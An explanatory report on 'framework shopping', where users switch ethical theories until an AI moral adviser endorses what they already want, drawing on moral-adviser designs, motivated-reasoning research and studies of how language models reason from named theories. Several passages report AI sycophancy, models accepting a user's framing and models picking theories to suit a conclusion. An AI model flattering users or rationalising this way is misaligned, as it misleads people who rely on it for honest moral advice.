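# Framework shopping: users who change ethical theory until an AI adviser approves what they want to do

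## What framework shopping is and how AI moral advisers make it possible

Framework shopping means switching the ethical theory behind moral advice because the advice was unwelcome, and stopping once a theory approves of what one already wanted to do. It requires an adviser that can reason from several theories on request, as an AI moral adviser can. An AI moral adviser is any AI system that a person asks what they ought to do, including a general chatbot not designed for the purpose.

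In this report, an ethical framework is a general theory of right action that an adviser can use to derive a verdict on a particular case. The verdict is that an action is permitted, forbidden or required. It is an endorsement when it permits or recommends the action the user already preferred.

### Five frameworks

According to act utilitarianism, the right action is the available one expected to produce the best balance of happiness over unhappiness, with each person's happiness counting equally. Kantian ethics derives duties from one moral law, the Categorical Imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and never to treat a person merely as a means. SMU's *Choosing Ethical Theories, Codes & Principles* gives the textbook reading, on which those duties allow no exceptions for the greater good. In virtue ethics, the right action is what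 a person of good character would do. Such a person is honest, compassionate and brave, and has the practical wisdom to see what those traits require in the situation.

Contractualism holds that an action is right if the agent can justify it to everyone it affects, on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) models this as an imagined negotiation in which each affected party gives reasons for or against the action and the strongest objections decide the outcome. Care ethics gives priority to responsibilities that come from relationships, above all responsibilities to people who depend on the agent, and relies more on attention to their needs than on impartial rules.

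SMU calls the standard classroom picture of ethical theory a cartoon of the real thing. Compost Collective's *Moral Theories* (2025), an open textbook chapter, warns that people facing a practical question in a field such as biomedicine do not usually pick a favourite theory and apply it. An AI adviser that lets users select a theory invites them to do just that. Levine, in *why ambitious ethical theories don’t serve applied ethics*, describes a stalemate among several academically respectable theories, with individuals drawn to one or another by intuition or sheer preference. A user who switches frameworks can therefore claim to have moved to a position that serious people hold.

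### Maya's case

Maya has accepted a job. Before she starts, a second employer offers her better pay, which would help her support a parent. She wants to withdraw from the first job and asks an AI adviser whether that is morally permissible. She asks for a Kantian answer, and the adviser says withdrawing would be wrong. She asks for a contractualist answer, and it again says withdrawing would be wrong. Then she asks for an act utilitarian answer, is told she may withdraw, and ends the conversation.

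| Framework | Verdict on withdrawing | Reason | Maya's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | Forbidden | Accepting was a promise, and acceptances would mean nothing if everyone dropped them for better pay | Tried first |
| Contractualism | Forbidden | The first employer, having turned other candidates away, could reasonably reject a rule that allows this | Tried second |
| Act utilitarianism | Permitted | The benefit to Maya and her parent exceeds the cost of filling the post again | Tried third, then stopped |
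| Virtue ethics | Forbidden | A trustworthy person keeps a commitment on which others have begun to rely | Not tried |
| Care ethics | Permitted | The parent depends on Maya in a way that the employer does not | Not tried |

The verdicts in the table are stipulated for illustration, and adherents of each framework could dispute them. A Kantian might answer that both sides of an employment contract understand it to allow withdrawal with notice, so Maya never promised to stay. A utilitarian who counted the rejected candidates and the damage to general trust might conclude that she should not withdraw. (If withdrawing has the best expected result, a strict act utilitarian would say that Maya ought to withdraw, not just that she is permitted to. Either answer endorses withdrawing.) The contractualist could include the parent's objections in the negotiation, the virtue ethicist could count devotion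 to family among the virtues, and the care ethicist could ask what Maya owes to colleagues who have planned around her arrival.

### Neighbouring practices

Maya's conduct counts as framework shopping because of her reason for each change and the point at which she stops. Someone who consulted all five frameworks out of curiosity, with no action already in mind, would not be shopping. Neither would someone who left Kantian ethics because of an argument against it that would have persuaded her whatever it implied about the job. All three might ask the same questions, so a transcript alone does not show which of them typed it.

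Unlike framework shopping, sycophancy is a fault in the AI system, which tends to agree with or flatter the user when the case does not warrant it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), for instance, counts siding with whoever narrates a dilemma as moral sycophancy. A sycophantic adviser might have told Maya that Kant would be happy for her to withdraw, and she would then have had no need to try another framework. But an adviser entirely free of sycophancy, which applied each framework accurately and without regard to her wishes, would still have given her the utilitarian endorsement on the third request, so curing sycophancy would leave framework shopping possible.

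Maya could also have reworded the facts, keeping the Kantian framework but changing her description of the case until the verdict changed. She might have written that she had only "expressed interest" in the first job, or left out that the employer had already turned other people away. Anyone who knew the true facts could catch this, whereas in framework shopping the facts can stay accurate and complete throughout.

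Asking a second adviser also differs from framework shopping, and is often sensible. A second doctor may know something the first did not, and a second chatbot may reason better or make fewer mistakes about employment law. The two advisers may disagree for reasons other than ethical theory. But asking a second adviser becomes framework shopping when a person picks the adviser for their theory, as Maya would if she took her question to a friend because she knew he was a utilitarian.

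### The artificial moral advisor

The best-known design that gives users control over the moral standard predates today's chatbots. Giubilini and Savulescu proposed it in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017), starting from the observation that people fall short of principles they already hold. For example, a committed environmentalist might throw a paper cup into the wrong bin because she does not know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents go, and software could find this out for her.

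Their adviser starts from moral criteria that the user supplies. These may be values, goals or principles, and animal welfare is one example they give. The system then gathers the facts that those criteria make relevant. If the user wants a restaurant, it looks for places that serve vegetarian food or avoid meat from intensive farms. It assesses the options against the criteria and returns the one that best meets them, and it might also rank the others by how closely they comply. The criteria can be as broad as a whole theory. A strict utilitarian's adviser would base its advice on expected utility alone, while another person's would weigh expected utility against, say, religious requirements.

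Giubilini and Savulescu base their AI adviser on the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth used to explain moral statements. This observer is an imagined judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Their adviser gives conditional advice of the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", rather than the absolute judgements of Firth's observer. They make this change because people disagree about what counts as moral and because they want the software to respect the user's autonomy.

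The same change creates two openings for Maya. The first arises because few people have a worked-out theory to enter. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that the software might ask the user which criteria she wants to use "on a specific occasion", then store her answers and build rules for later advice. They mean this to aid self-knowledge, but a user who already knows what she wants to do can name whichever criteria will approve it, and her stored answers restrain her only if she cannot replace them. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) look back on designs of this kind and acknowledge that users can update and adjust the values they provide.

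Users could also shop for a framework by choosing among ready-made versions of the adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a Catholic expert entering criteria that follow Catholic doctrine, a utilitarian philosopher doing the same for utilitarianism, and users choosing between the results. This would help someone who wants to be a good Catholic but does not know what the doctrine implies for her case. It would also let Maya find out that utilitarianism permits her to withdraw, even if she neither understands nor believes the theory.

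The consistency requirement they carry over from Firth does not prevent this. It requires the system to return the same output whenever it receives the same moral criteria, selects the same facts as relevant and gets the same type of request. It does not limit how the user may change the criteria from one request to the next. Maya's adviser meets the requirement, since it would again answer "forbidden" if she asked for the Kantian verdict again tomorrow.

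The proposal's safeguards would not stop her either. Giubilini and Savulescu want a pool of moral experts to install "moral filters" so that the system never advises killing or stealing, whatever criteria it receives. These filters would keep out a psychopath's principles but presumably let through all five frameworks in the table, because Giubilini and Savulescu want the system to accept the widest possible range of moral criteria, and withdrawing from a job is nothing like theft.

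Users can also shop for approval without a menu of theories, by reordering their values. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares the 2018 proposal with an earlier one, by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, in which the user enters a ranking of values. Maya could get her endorsement from that adviser by moving family support above promise-keeping. Landes and colleagues object that neither design pushes people to question the values they enter, and that users may feel their moral work is done once they have configured the system.

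Giubilini and colleagues have since proposed a hypothetical successor called iSAGE, a language model adapted to one person's writings and past choices. It would infer that person's values and track how they change. This would leave less room for shopping, because a long record is harder to alter than a setting, although the user would still choose which texts go into it. But the same paper also suggests that users might consult a model of a favourite philosopher and "Ask Peter Singer", which would again let them choose from a menu of moral views.

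Maya can shop for frameworks with a general chatbot and doesn't need any of these designs. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which treats language models as moral assistants, points out that nobody can assess the moral significance of an action's consequences without some background moral theory. A chatbot's answer therefore draws on a theory, whether or not it states one, and a user can ask for a different one by name. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this systematically by having a model argue dilemmas from five assigned frameworks, which are similar to the five above.

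People do bring AI advisers questions like Maya's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes long conversations about spending, dating and career paths in which users repeatedly sought permission, with questions such as "am I doing the right thing". *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's moral advice influenced users' judgements, and adds that chatbots can readily offer the advice users desire. These findings are evidence that users seek approval and that chatbots can easily give it, but not that users switch frameworks to get it. How often they do so is an open question.

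### From Sartre's priest to "self-reinforcing cheerleading"

The worry that people choose their advice by choosing their adviser is much older than AI. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil who came to him during the war. The pupil's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to go to England and join the Free French. But his mother, estranged from a husband who leaned towards collaboration, lived only for her remaining son. Sartre saw him hesitating between a morality of personal devotion and one that was broader but more debatable. General doctrine did not help him decide. Under Kant's rule against treating people as means, he would wrong his mother if he left and the men fighting on his behalf if he stayed.

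If Sartre's pupil had gone to a priest, he would have chosen the kind of advice he got by choosing which priest to ask, because some priests were in the resistance, some collaborated and some were waiting for the war to turn. Sartre concludes that "to choose an adviser is nevertheless to commit oneself by that choice". He applies this to himself as well. The pupil knew what Sartre would say before asking him, and Sartre told him that he was free and must choose.

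Sartre's point is about responsibility, and he does not accuse the pupil of hunting for approval. Maya's case is also easier than the pupil's. The pupil had to predict the priest's advice from what he knew of the man, whereas Maya can read the verdict first and then decide whether that was the framework she wanted. She can get a second framework from the same adviser by typing one line, without the extra visit and possible embarrassment of consulting a second priest.

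In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) apply Sartre's example to Giubilini and Savulescu's design. They argue that the user still has to decide whether to trust the software, accept its recommendation or look for a second opinion, and that these are all moral decisions of her own. They also raise Sextus Empiricus's problem of the criterion. To tell good moral advice from bad, a person must already know what good moral advice is, and someone who knows that has little use for the adviser. Maya avoids this problem by using her preference as the criterion.

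Liu and colleagues base their prediction about actual users on motivated cognition, the tendency to accept or attack information according to how well it fits one's existing outlook. They cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI system's judgement depended on whether it agreed with their prior political and moral intuitions. They expect users of an AI moral adviser to likewise follow the recommendations they like and reject the rest, which would degrade the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". A version that learned from its users' reactions could make this worse by recommending more of what they had accepted before.

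They describe selective acceptance of advice, which stops short of framework shopping. If Maya had ignored the Kantian verdict, she would have acted against the only advice she had. By changing the framework, she gets a favourable verdict that she can repeat to the first employer or to herself, and the theory attached to it makes the cheerleading more persuasive.

Liu and colleagues also fault the 2018 design for assuming that each person has one stable set of moral values. They argue that values shift with experience and context, often usefully, and that no one is ever free enough of bias to enter their "true" values. This criticism also counts against preventing framework shopping by locking each user's framework in place. Giubilini and Savulescu defend some changes of theory after an unwelcome answer as steps in moral reflection. A designer who wants to allow such changes but discourage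 framework shopping could warn users that frameworks disagree, show every framework's verdict at once, or make the adviser resist repeated switching.

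## How people choose moral principles to fit a conclusion they want

In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, the wish for a conclusion affects which considerations a person looks for, accepts or rejects. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), an influential account of how this works, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. A person can have both at once. Maya, for example, may sincerely want to know whether it is permissible to withdraw from the job and also hope to hear that it is.

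### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda argues that a person with a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support that conclusion, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it better. For example, someone who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls more of her past successes than of her failures. She may also form a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She then feels justified in her conclusion because she does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she could have argued for the opposite if she had wanted to believe it.

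Kunda, Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong found direct evidence of this search. They led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall how they had behaved in the past. Students who had come to value introversion recalled more examples of introverted behaviour and tended to recall them first. In a related experiment, such students were also quicker to recall introverted behaviour and slower to recall extraverted behaviour.

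A wish can also affect when the search ends. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean setting an acceptable level and taking the first option that reaches it. In framework shopping, the acceptable level is the adviser's approval. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, whose work Kunda discusses, holds that people with different goals think through much the same sequence but stop at different points. Kunda thinks goals can also lead people straight to different beliefs and rules. Maya's search could fit either account. She worked through three frameworks and stopped at the one she liked, but if she had known that utilitarians weigh benefits against harms, she might have started there.

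People also apply a lower standard to welcome reasons than to unwelcome ones. Peter Ditto and David Lopez called this "motivated skepticism" in 1992. Maya might challenge the Kantian verdict by asking whether accepting a job is really a promise and whether employers expect some people to drop out. She doesn't want to ask equally hard questions about the utilitarian verdict, such as how long the post will stay empty and who will do the work in the meantime, because the answers could lose her the endorsement.

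Wanting to be accurate can reduce some biases. Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their beliefs to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. This worked only if they learned of the requirement before they saw the evidence. Learning of it afterwards made no difference, even if they had not yet given a judgement. Trying harder does not always help either, because people who think a faulty method is the best one may use it more when they want to be accurate.

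### Why the justification has to look reasonable

Kunda argues that people cannot believe something merely because they want to. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot do so, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Much of her evidence comes from experiments in which people argue for something they do not believe. In one, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a comparison group, but they still opposed it. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people who had described a dull task as "very enjoyable" and "a lot of fun" later rated it only 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. Extraverts who had come to value introversion rated themselves less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still much more extraverted than introverts did.

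A list of respectable ethical theories makes an acceptable justification much easier to find. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, point out that "abortion is wrong because I don't like it" gives nobody else a reason to agree. Appealing to a general principle makes the same judgement look less like a personal preference. Maya cannot tell the first employer that withdrawing is permissible because she wants the money, but she can cite utilitarianism. She did not have to invent the theory, and its defenders have already answered many of the obvious objections.

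Research by David Dunning and colleagues, which Kunda reviews, showed how choosing a standard can help people reach a flattering conclusion. Most people rate themselves above average on many traits, especially ambiguous ones such as sensitivity, which each person can define by the qualities she has. This tendency weakened when the researchers made everyone use a specific definition. "Morally permissible" is similarly open to different standards, so a user who can choose the ethical framework can choose how she judges herself.

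Framework shopping fits Kunda's account less well in one respect. The people she describes keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice how selective they have been, but Maya can see two refusals on the screen above the endorsement. To keep thinking of herself as impartial, she would have to explain them away, perhaps by deciding that Kant was always too rigid. Or she may not be deceiving herself, and may only want something presentable to tell the employer. Both would be framework shopping, but only a user who has convinced herself is likely to feel that the endorsement has settled the question.

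In the 1970s, critics of the idea of motivated reasoning argued that the experiments then available could all be explained without appealing to people's wishes. People might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda replies that people who argue against their own view change their attitudes if they freely chose to make the argument, but not if they had little choice, even when they say the same things. The change also depends on discomfort that they cannot attribute to another cause. Prior belief alone does not easily account for either finding. The same objection applies to moral principles, though, because a person who appeals to different principles in different cases may sincerely think that the cases differ.

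### Choosing a principle by who is sacrificed

Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2009), in *Motivated Moral Reasoning*, describe two ways a wish can change a moral judgement. It can change how responsible someone seems for an act, or which moral principles people use to evaluate it. If Maya decided that the first employer had pressured her into accepting, she would be changing how responsible she seemed. Framework shopping is an example of changing the principles, which Uhlmann and colleagues tested in five experiments.

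Uhlmann and colleagues measured whether participants favored consequentialism or deontology. Consequentialists judge acts by how much good they produce, and act utilitarianism is one form of this view. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they lead to a better result, and Kantian ethics is the best-known deontological theory. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether a particular sacrifice was justified and whether they agreed with general statements, such as that people should never violate certain core principles even for a better outcome. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score for endorsing consequentialism.

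The researchers first looked for a feature of victims that people consider irrelevant. Of 238 students, 87% said that a victim's race should not affect whether it is acceptable to harm him for a greater good, and 87% said the same of nationality. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ on this. The experiments then varied the victim's race or nationality and compared participants with different politics.

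| Dilemma | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people | 88 students | The man was "Tyrone Payton", saving members of the New York Philharmonic, or "Chip Ellsworth III", saving members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra | Liberals endorsed consequentialism more when Chip died (p = .002); more conservative participants showed no reliable difference |
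| Throwing a dying man off an overcrowded lifeboat | 176 students and members of the public | Only the man's name | Same pattern, with a smaller difference among liberals (p = .02) |
| The trolley dilemma, in both versions | 38 students | Which version came first | Liberals' answers depended on the version they saw first, and then stayed the same |
| A military attack in Iraq that kills civilians | 144 students | Americans killed Iraqi civilians, or Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians | Conservatives endorsed consequentialism more when the victims were Iraqi (p = .01); liberals showed no reliable difference |
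| The same attack, after a word puzzle | 92 students | The puzzle contained patriotic or multicultural words | Patriotic words raised the average score from 3.59 to 4.17 when the victims were Iraqi, with no reliable difference when they were American |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the variation had no real effect.)

Liberals might have had a sincere reason for answering differently about Chip and Tyrone, such as a belief that past injustice gives a Black man's life an extra claim to protection. Uhlmann and colleagues tested this by giving the same people both versions of the trolley dilemma. Someone who thought race mattered should have answered the two versions differently, but the correlation between participants' answers was .98, and 24 of the 38 gave exactly the same score to both. When asked afterwards, every participant said race should not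 count in such decisions.

These results make it unlikely that participants were applying a principle about race that they were prepared to defend. They are weaker evidence that participants held some other stable principle, because a person who sees both names may realise what the researchers are comparing and match her answers to avoid looking prejudiced. The evidence that politics affected the first answer is also weaker than the p-value of .032 reported by Uhlmann and colleagues implies. They list 68 degrees of freedom for only 38 people, which suggests that they counted each person's two almost identical answers as separate observations. If so, the correct p-value would be higher.

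The lifeboat dilemma gives the clearest comparison because only the man's name changed between versions, whereas the trolley dilemma also changed the people he would save. The name may still have suggested wealth as well as race, since "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich. Among the participants from the general public, 92% said that imagining the man as another race would not have changed their answers.

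The Iraq dilemma leaves more room for sincere disagreement, because its two versions differed in who carried out the attack as well as in who died. A conservative could have believed that killing civilians as a side effect is acceptable only in a just war, and that the Americans were fighting one and the insurgents were not. She would then have been applying one principle consistently to both cases. The question about nationality would not have revealed this, because it covered only the victims.

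The word puzzle came closest to changing what participants wanted to conclude. Uhlmann and colleagues assigned the words at random, so the groups should not have differed beforehand in their views on the war. But the result only just reached significance (p = .05), and studies that use such subtle cues to influence judgement have often failed to replicate. The patriotic words might also have changed what participants believed about the attack, not just what they wanted to conclude.

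A further problem is that all five experiments measured endorsement of consequentialism with a score that combined judgements of the particular killing with agreement to general statements. A participant could have raised her score by approving of the killing without changing her mind about the general principle. Related evidence comes from other researchers. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, report that liberals and conservatives differ in the moral values they endorse in ways that depend on which group is being judged. This supports the general idea, but it concerns broad moral values and does not repeat the trolley or lifeboat experiments.

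The participants who saw both versions of the trolley dilemma also behaved unlike Maya. They gave the same answer to the second version as to the first, even though liberals who saw the second version first tended to answer differently. A framework shopper instead keeps the case fixed and changes the principle. People may be reluctant to drop a principle they have just endorsed, at least when the inconsistency is easy to see. An AI adviser may weaken that reluctance, because Maya could ask what a Kantian would say without ever saying that she agreed with Kant.

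### Whether philosophers' principles are more stable

Most of these participants were students, and people who have thought hard about ethical theory might be less easily swayed. Philosophers have defended their own intuitions this way, arguing that even if untrained people's moral judgements shift for irrelevant reasons, trained philosophers' judgements may not. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this argument the expertise defence.

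Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether people choose moral principles to fit their conclusions by changing the order in which they read moral cases. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the other, Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the man. But people who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly, and so are more likely to rate both actions the same. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* that 73% of professional philosophers who read Push first rated the two actions equally, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. The difference was about as large for non-philosophers.

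The experiment then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. If correct, the doctrine could explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first, but only 46% if they had read Push first. The philosophers also read a pair of cases about moral luck. When the order of both pairs encouraged them to judge the two cases in each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders were reversed. Among ethics specialists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%.

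All the philosophers had read the same cases before they reached this question, and the experiment varied only the order, so different beliefs about the facts are unlikely to explain the gap. Schwitzgebel concludes that the order influenced how some philosophers judged the cases, and that they then endorsed whichever principle justified those judgements. He thinks philosophical skill in cases like these is partly skill in finding principles to rationalise a judgement already made.

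Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that this may be a sound way to do ethics, since some philosophers think people should start from judgements about cases and look for the principles behind them. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle chosen afterwards may still be true and well defended. He worries that the choice depended on which case the philosophers happened to read first, which they themselves would not accept as a reason. Maya's wish for better pay raises a similar worry, since wanting the money is no reason to think that utilitarianism is true.

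The finding about principles has not held up well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a larger experiment on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone read Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor that drops the victim into the boxcar's path.

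The order of the cases still affected how participants judged them. Across all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came second, compared with 24% when it came first. Philosophers were no less affected than the comparison group, and neither the instructions nor the enforced delay reduced the effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems were not reliably less affected.

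But the order no longer had the expected effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 59% of those who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who read it second, a non-significant difference in the opposite direction from the one expected. Non-philosophers also differed in the unexpected direction, with 51% and 58% endorsing it, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not explain why. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the earlier study and did not already know of research on philosophers' responses to trolley problems. In that group the doctrine was endorsed by 55% of those who read Switch first and 54% of those who read it second, but the group is so small that the result is compatible with both the original 16-point gap and no effect.

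The 2015 experiment did find other signs that people fit principles to their judgements. Participants also said whether harming someone personally, face to face, is morally better or worse than doing so less directly. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read Drop called personal harm better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Push and 50% after reading Drop, although the victim's death is a means to saving the others in both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that people disliked the physical contact in Push and used the doctrine as a convenient explanation. These effects are modest and did not appear in both groups, so the evidence that judgements about cases shape principles is much weaker than the evidence that the order of cases shapes those judgements.

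None of the philosophers stood to gain from either answer, so the experiments do not show people choosing principles to reach a conclusion they want. Schwitzgebel suspects that a wish to be consistent was part of the cause, but a person can satisfy that wish with almost any conclusion. The results are still relevant to framework shopping because they show that training and a short period of reflection do not make moral judgements immune to irrelevant influences. A user who knows a lot of ethics may be no better protected than Maya, and would have more theories to draw on.

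### What a direct test would look like

These experiments studied how people choose moral principles, but they did not test whether people shop for them. Uhlmann and colleagues' participants had political sympathies but nothing to gain personally, and the philosophers had no obvious stake. No participant received an unwelcome verdict and then had the chance to ask for another.

Researchers could test directly whether people shop for frameworks by asking them to describe a moral decision they are facing and say what they would like to do. An AI adviser would then give each person a verdict from one framework, chosen at random, and let her ask for others. The researchers would also randomise whether the first verdict was favourable, using only decisions on which the framework could plausibly support either answer. People who shop for frameworks should ask for another one more often after an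 unfavourable verdict, and should tend to stop at the first favourable verdict, whichever theory it comes from. People who were only curious would be about as likely to continue after either kind of verdict. People committed to one theory would tend to stop when they reached it, even if they disliked its answer.

The old objection to motivated reasoning would still apply, since someone who already believed her plan was permissible might question an unfavourable verdict because she thought it was mistaken. To check this, the researchers could show the same decisions to people who had nothing to gain but had been equally confident that the plan was permissible. If the people facing the decision still switched theories more often after an unfavourable verdict, their prior beliefs alone would not explain the difference.

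## How language models argue for whichever framework the user names

A user who dislikes an AI adviser's verdict can name another ethical framework, retell the case from another viewpoint, or push back on the answer. Only the first is framework shopping in the strict sense. But a user could do all three in one conversation, and retelling the case or pushing back could lead the adviser to approve while still nominally applying the original framework. Researchers have mostly studied these tactics separately, often on models that developers have since replaced.

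### Reasoning from a named theory

MoReBench-Theory, part of *MOREBENCH* (2025), tests whether models can reason from a theory they are told to use. It covers act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism, but not care ethics. Contractarianism, unlike contractualism, derives morality from the rules that people would accept in a bargain where each wanted the most for themselves.

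The test has 150 scenarios, 30 for each theory. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote a marking scheme for each scenario, based strictly on the assigned theory. Each scheme lists criteria weighted from −3 (badly damaging to an answer) to +3 (essential). A response scores 100% if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0% if it does the reverse. Another language model marks the responses.

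Across 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for act utilitarianism. Averages were lower for virtue ethics (58.0%) and contractarianism (56.7%), where scores also varied more between models. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. Scores for contractualism ranged from 41.3% to 72.0%.

*MOREBENCH* suggests that models may do better on utilitarian and Kantian reasoning because academic writing discusses those theories more, or because of how developers train models on people's preferences, but it tests neither explanation. Since each theory had its own scenarios, some of the gap could also come from harder scenarios or stricter marking for the other theories.

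The criteria mainly assess reasoning, so a score of 65% does not mean that a third of the verdicts were wrong. The main results also come from the text a model produces while working towards an answer, or a summary of it, rather than from the reply a user would read. The scores do show that models leave out much of what a specialist would expect from a given theory, and Maya, who has never studied virtue ethics, would probably not notice the omissions.

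These lapses help a framework shopper because she acts only on the ones that favour her. Suppose virtue ethics forbids Maya to withdraw. If the model misapplies it and permits withdrawal, she accepts the endorsement and stops looking. If the model wrongly forbids withdrawal under another theory, she tries the next one. Suppose instead that all five frameworks forbid an action, and the model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly permitting it under each. A user who tries all five then has a 41% chance of getting at least one endorsement.

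She could also send the same request again and hope for a different answer, but this seems less likely to work. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models three times each, with reasoning on and off. Under any one setting, the yes-or-no verdict varied between repeats on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios.

### Which theories models use unprompted

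Madur also asked the models to label the framework behind each verdict, choosing from the five in Maya's case or "other". Every model labelled at least 75% of its verdicts utilitarian or deontological. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its verdicts utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 labelled between 41% and 45% of its verdicts deontological. A user who names no theory is therefore likely to get advice that the model would label utilitarian or deontological.

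Turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, changed its theory label more often than its verdict. For GPT-5.5, the verdict changed on 6% of scenarios and the label on 11%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the verdict changed on 1% and the label on 9%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. This suggests that models can attach different theories to the same conclusion. But a choice of six labels leaves more room for change than a choice of two verdicts, and no outside ethicists checked the scenarios.

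*When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a related pattern in about 14,300 recommendations to organisations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When a case emphasised scarce resources, the models were 12 percentage points more likely to endorse the proposed action, and utilitarian reasoning became 6.7 points more common. When a case emphasised fair procedures, they endorsed the action less often and appealed more to virtue and justice. The preprint calls this "adaptive rationalization" and suggests that the models picked theories to suit their conclusions. However, the changes in how often they used each theory are small, and a sensible adviser might also say more about consequences when resources are short.

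Models also mix theories within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral scenarios in four steps. Another model then divided 100 points among five theories for each step, according to how much the reasoning drew on each theory. The leading theory changed from one step to the next more than half the time, and fewer than 18% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout. Many of these changes may have been slight, because the theory that most often led a step averaged under 30 points at that step, and an even split would have given each theory 20.

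In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues compared letting the models choose theories freely with telling them to use only one. When the models reasoned step by step, the instruction reduced their agreement with the benchmark's answers from 60.8% to 53.4%. The models may have applied single theories badly, but applying them well could also lower agreement, because strict Kantian or contractarian reasoning sometimes contradicts the everyday judgements that such benchmarks treat as correct.

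### Training a model to argue under any framework

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model by rewarding it for arguing well from assigned frameworks. The model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with about 4.5 billion effective parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). A larger model found dilemmas in four classic novels and wrote the two competing duties in each as logical statements. A logic program then checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

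During training, the model wrote eight answers for each dilemma and framework, all arguing from that framework. The same model then judged every pair of answers on the quality of their arguments. It compared each pair twice, in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the order changed its preference. The researchers used the results to give each answer a strength score, and subtracted a penalty if the answer was longer than the others. They then trained the model to be more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

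Training compared Kantian answers only with other Kantian answers, so the model was never rewarded for preferring one theory to another. Nothing outside the model checked whether an answer reached the verdict its theory supports. The logic program had confirmed that the duties conflicted, but it could not determine which duty should take priority.

Training made the model's verdicts more consistent. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its moral judgement did not improve in the same way. When everyday conflicts were presented from each party's viewpoint, the model sided with both narrators in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. It accepted a user's framing without challenge more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%, and became slightly worse at identifying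 the moral of a fable.

The answers changed most in how they sounded. As training went on, the model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and its style changed in much the same way under all five frameworks. Under Kantian instructions, its use of Kantian terms fell from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words. A user could easily mistake the firmer tone for a better grasp of Kant.

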